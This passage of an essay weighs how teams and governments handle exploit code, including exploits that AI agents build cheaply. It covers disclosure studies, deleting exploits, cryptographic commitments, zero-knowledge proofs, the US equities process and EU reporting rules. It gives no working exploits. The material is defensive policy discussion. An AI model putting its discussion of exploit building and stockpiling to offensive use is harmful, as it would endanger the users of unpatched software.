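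Few researchers seem to have thought much about the choice. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of papers on offensive AI agents, found that half did not release their code, but only 7% gave security as the reason. 91% protected their own laboratory from accidents caused by the agents, but only 15% offered concrete safeguards against misuse by others.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. When Carlini and colleagues described the model's abilities in April 2026, they left out the details of flaws that had no patch, which were more than 99% of those it had found. That protected users of the software, but Schneier objected that outsiders had to take much of the account on trust.

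### Published exploit code and later attacks

The first volume of *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, found that a flaw's chance of being exploited in the wild was seven times higher when public exploit code existed. This doesn't show that publishing the code causes attacks. Researchers and criminals are drawn to the same serious flaws in popular products, and people sometimes publish code because attacks have already begun.

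Studies of disclosure come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to track 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times afterwards. Ransbotham and Mitra (2011) studied security alerts from 960 organisations and found that after immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more organisations, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower.

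Patches also reveal flaws to attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded attacks on honeypots for a 2006 study and found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. These three studies measured the effect of releasing information about a flaw, but none isolated the effect of releasing a working exploit when a patch was already public.

EternalBlue is rough evidence that leaking a working exploit makes attacks more likely, even after a patch is out. For a month after Microsoft released its patch, attackers could have worked backwards from the fix to build an exploit, but no worm appeared. WannaCry came four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit. This is only one case, and an AI agent might now be able to turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

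Most public exploit code leads to no known attack, according to VulnCheck's figures for CVEs numbered in 2025. Withholding code doesn't visibly change the odds of an attack. The Next Web reports that attackers had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's disclosures. That is 0.8%, compared with 1.4% for all flaws, but one more case would have doubled the first rate.

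Publishing an exploit therefore probably does the most harm in the first weeks after a patch, when the target is easy to reach over the internet and few people could have written the exploit. GitHub, the largest host of public code, adopted a rule along these lines in 2021, after it removed an exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server during a wave of attacks and critics accused it of protecting Microsoft, its owner. The revised policy allows exploit code for research but lets GitHub restrict code that attackers are using in an active campaign.

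A patching team needs to know whether the attack worked, on which version, and whether the patch stopped it, but it does not need to publish its exploits.

### Keeping the verdict without the weapon

The simplest safeguard is to delete the exploit after the team has used it for the first test and again after patching, to check that the attack no longer works. The team can still keep a record of the CVE, the version and settings tested, the model, the date and the method of checking. If an agent can rebuild the exploit for three dollars, the team loses little by deleting it. A vendor that claims a theft would do no harm because its exploits are so cheap to replace therefore has little reason to keep them.

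Teams will find it harder to delete exploits that were expensive to build, because an agent that succeeded once may not succeed again. These exploits are also the most attractive to thieves, so a team that keeps them should store them outside its ordinary network, let few people open them, and log every use. The team should also protect the list of verdicts until it has fixed the vulnerabilities listed there.

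A cryptographic commitment lets someone prove later that they had a finding on a certain date, without revealing it then. Suppose *m* is the document that describes the finding and *r* is a long random number. The holder publishes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can practically recover the document from *c*, and the random number prevents outsiders from guessing short documents and testing each guess. The holder also can't swap in a different document later, because its fingerprint would not match. Once a patch is out, the holder reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

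Carlini and colleagues used this method for findings they could not yet describe. They published the fingerprints and promised to release the documents after disclosure. A vendor could commit to its verdicts in the same way, so that customers could later check that it had not changed them. But a commitment doesn't show that a document is true, because a holder can commit to a false claim or to an exploit that doesn't work.

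A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "I know an input that makes this program break its security rules", and the input stays secret. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues produced such proofs for real vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that leaked private data from servers.

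Zero-knowledge proofs suit unpatched flaws best, because a researcher could show a sceptical vendor or the public that the danger is real without giving attackers the exploit. For published flaws, where secrecy matters less, a vendor could use a proof to convince a customer or regulator without sending the exploit around. However, someone has to express the program's behaviour in mathematical form, which is slow for large software. To keep the calculation manageable, Cheesecloth reveals some information about which parts of the program ran. A proof about one program also doesn't cover the firewall, logins and settings around it.

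### Government stores

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws it discovers or keep them secret. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. A board from several departments weighs each flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations against the danger to the software's users. Its stated preference is to disclose, and each year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. An earlier version of the process existed while the NSA was using EternalBlue.

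Supporters argue that governments need to keep a few flaws secret to spy on hostile states, and that a secret flaw does little harm if nobody else finds it. Researchers disagree about how often others do. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Also in 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated 15% to 20% from different data. Agents that search the same popular software with similar models should raise this rate, and Anthropic has already found many duplicates among its own reports.

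Critics object that the process rests on policy instead of law, that agreements with outside suppliers can keep a flaw out of it, and that the public sees few results. The first public figures, for 2023, showed that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws but not how many they had kept. Officials reply that revealing the number kept would help adversaries. This dispute does not apply to a collection of exploits for published CVEs, because a flaw that is already public never enters the process. The government could build thousands of such exploits, in its new clearinghouse or elsewhere, without this board reviewing any.

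The European Union instead requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An agent's successful exploit on a test copy doesn't trigger the duty, which applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw.

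In October 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the act, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They warned that it would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which intruders could steal and governments could use for surveillance. They asked lawmakers to ban agencies from using the reports for spying and to require reports only after a patch was available. China has had a similar rule since 2021, which requires companies to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Microsoft wrote in 2022 that it might help Chinese state agencies stockpile them.

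EU lawmakers kept the deadline but let a national team delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons. They also required manufacturers to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit in the 72-hour notice, so the platform doesn't need working code. A thief who broke into the platform would learn which products had flaws that attackers were already using. That information is dangerous, but the thief would still have to build or buy an exploit, unless a manufacturer had attached one built by an agent to speed up the response.
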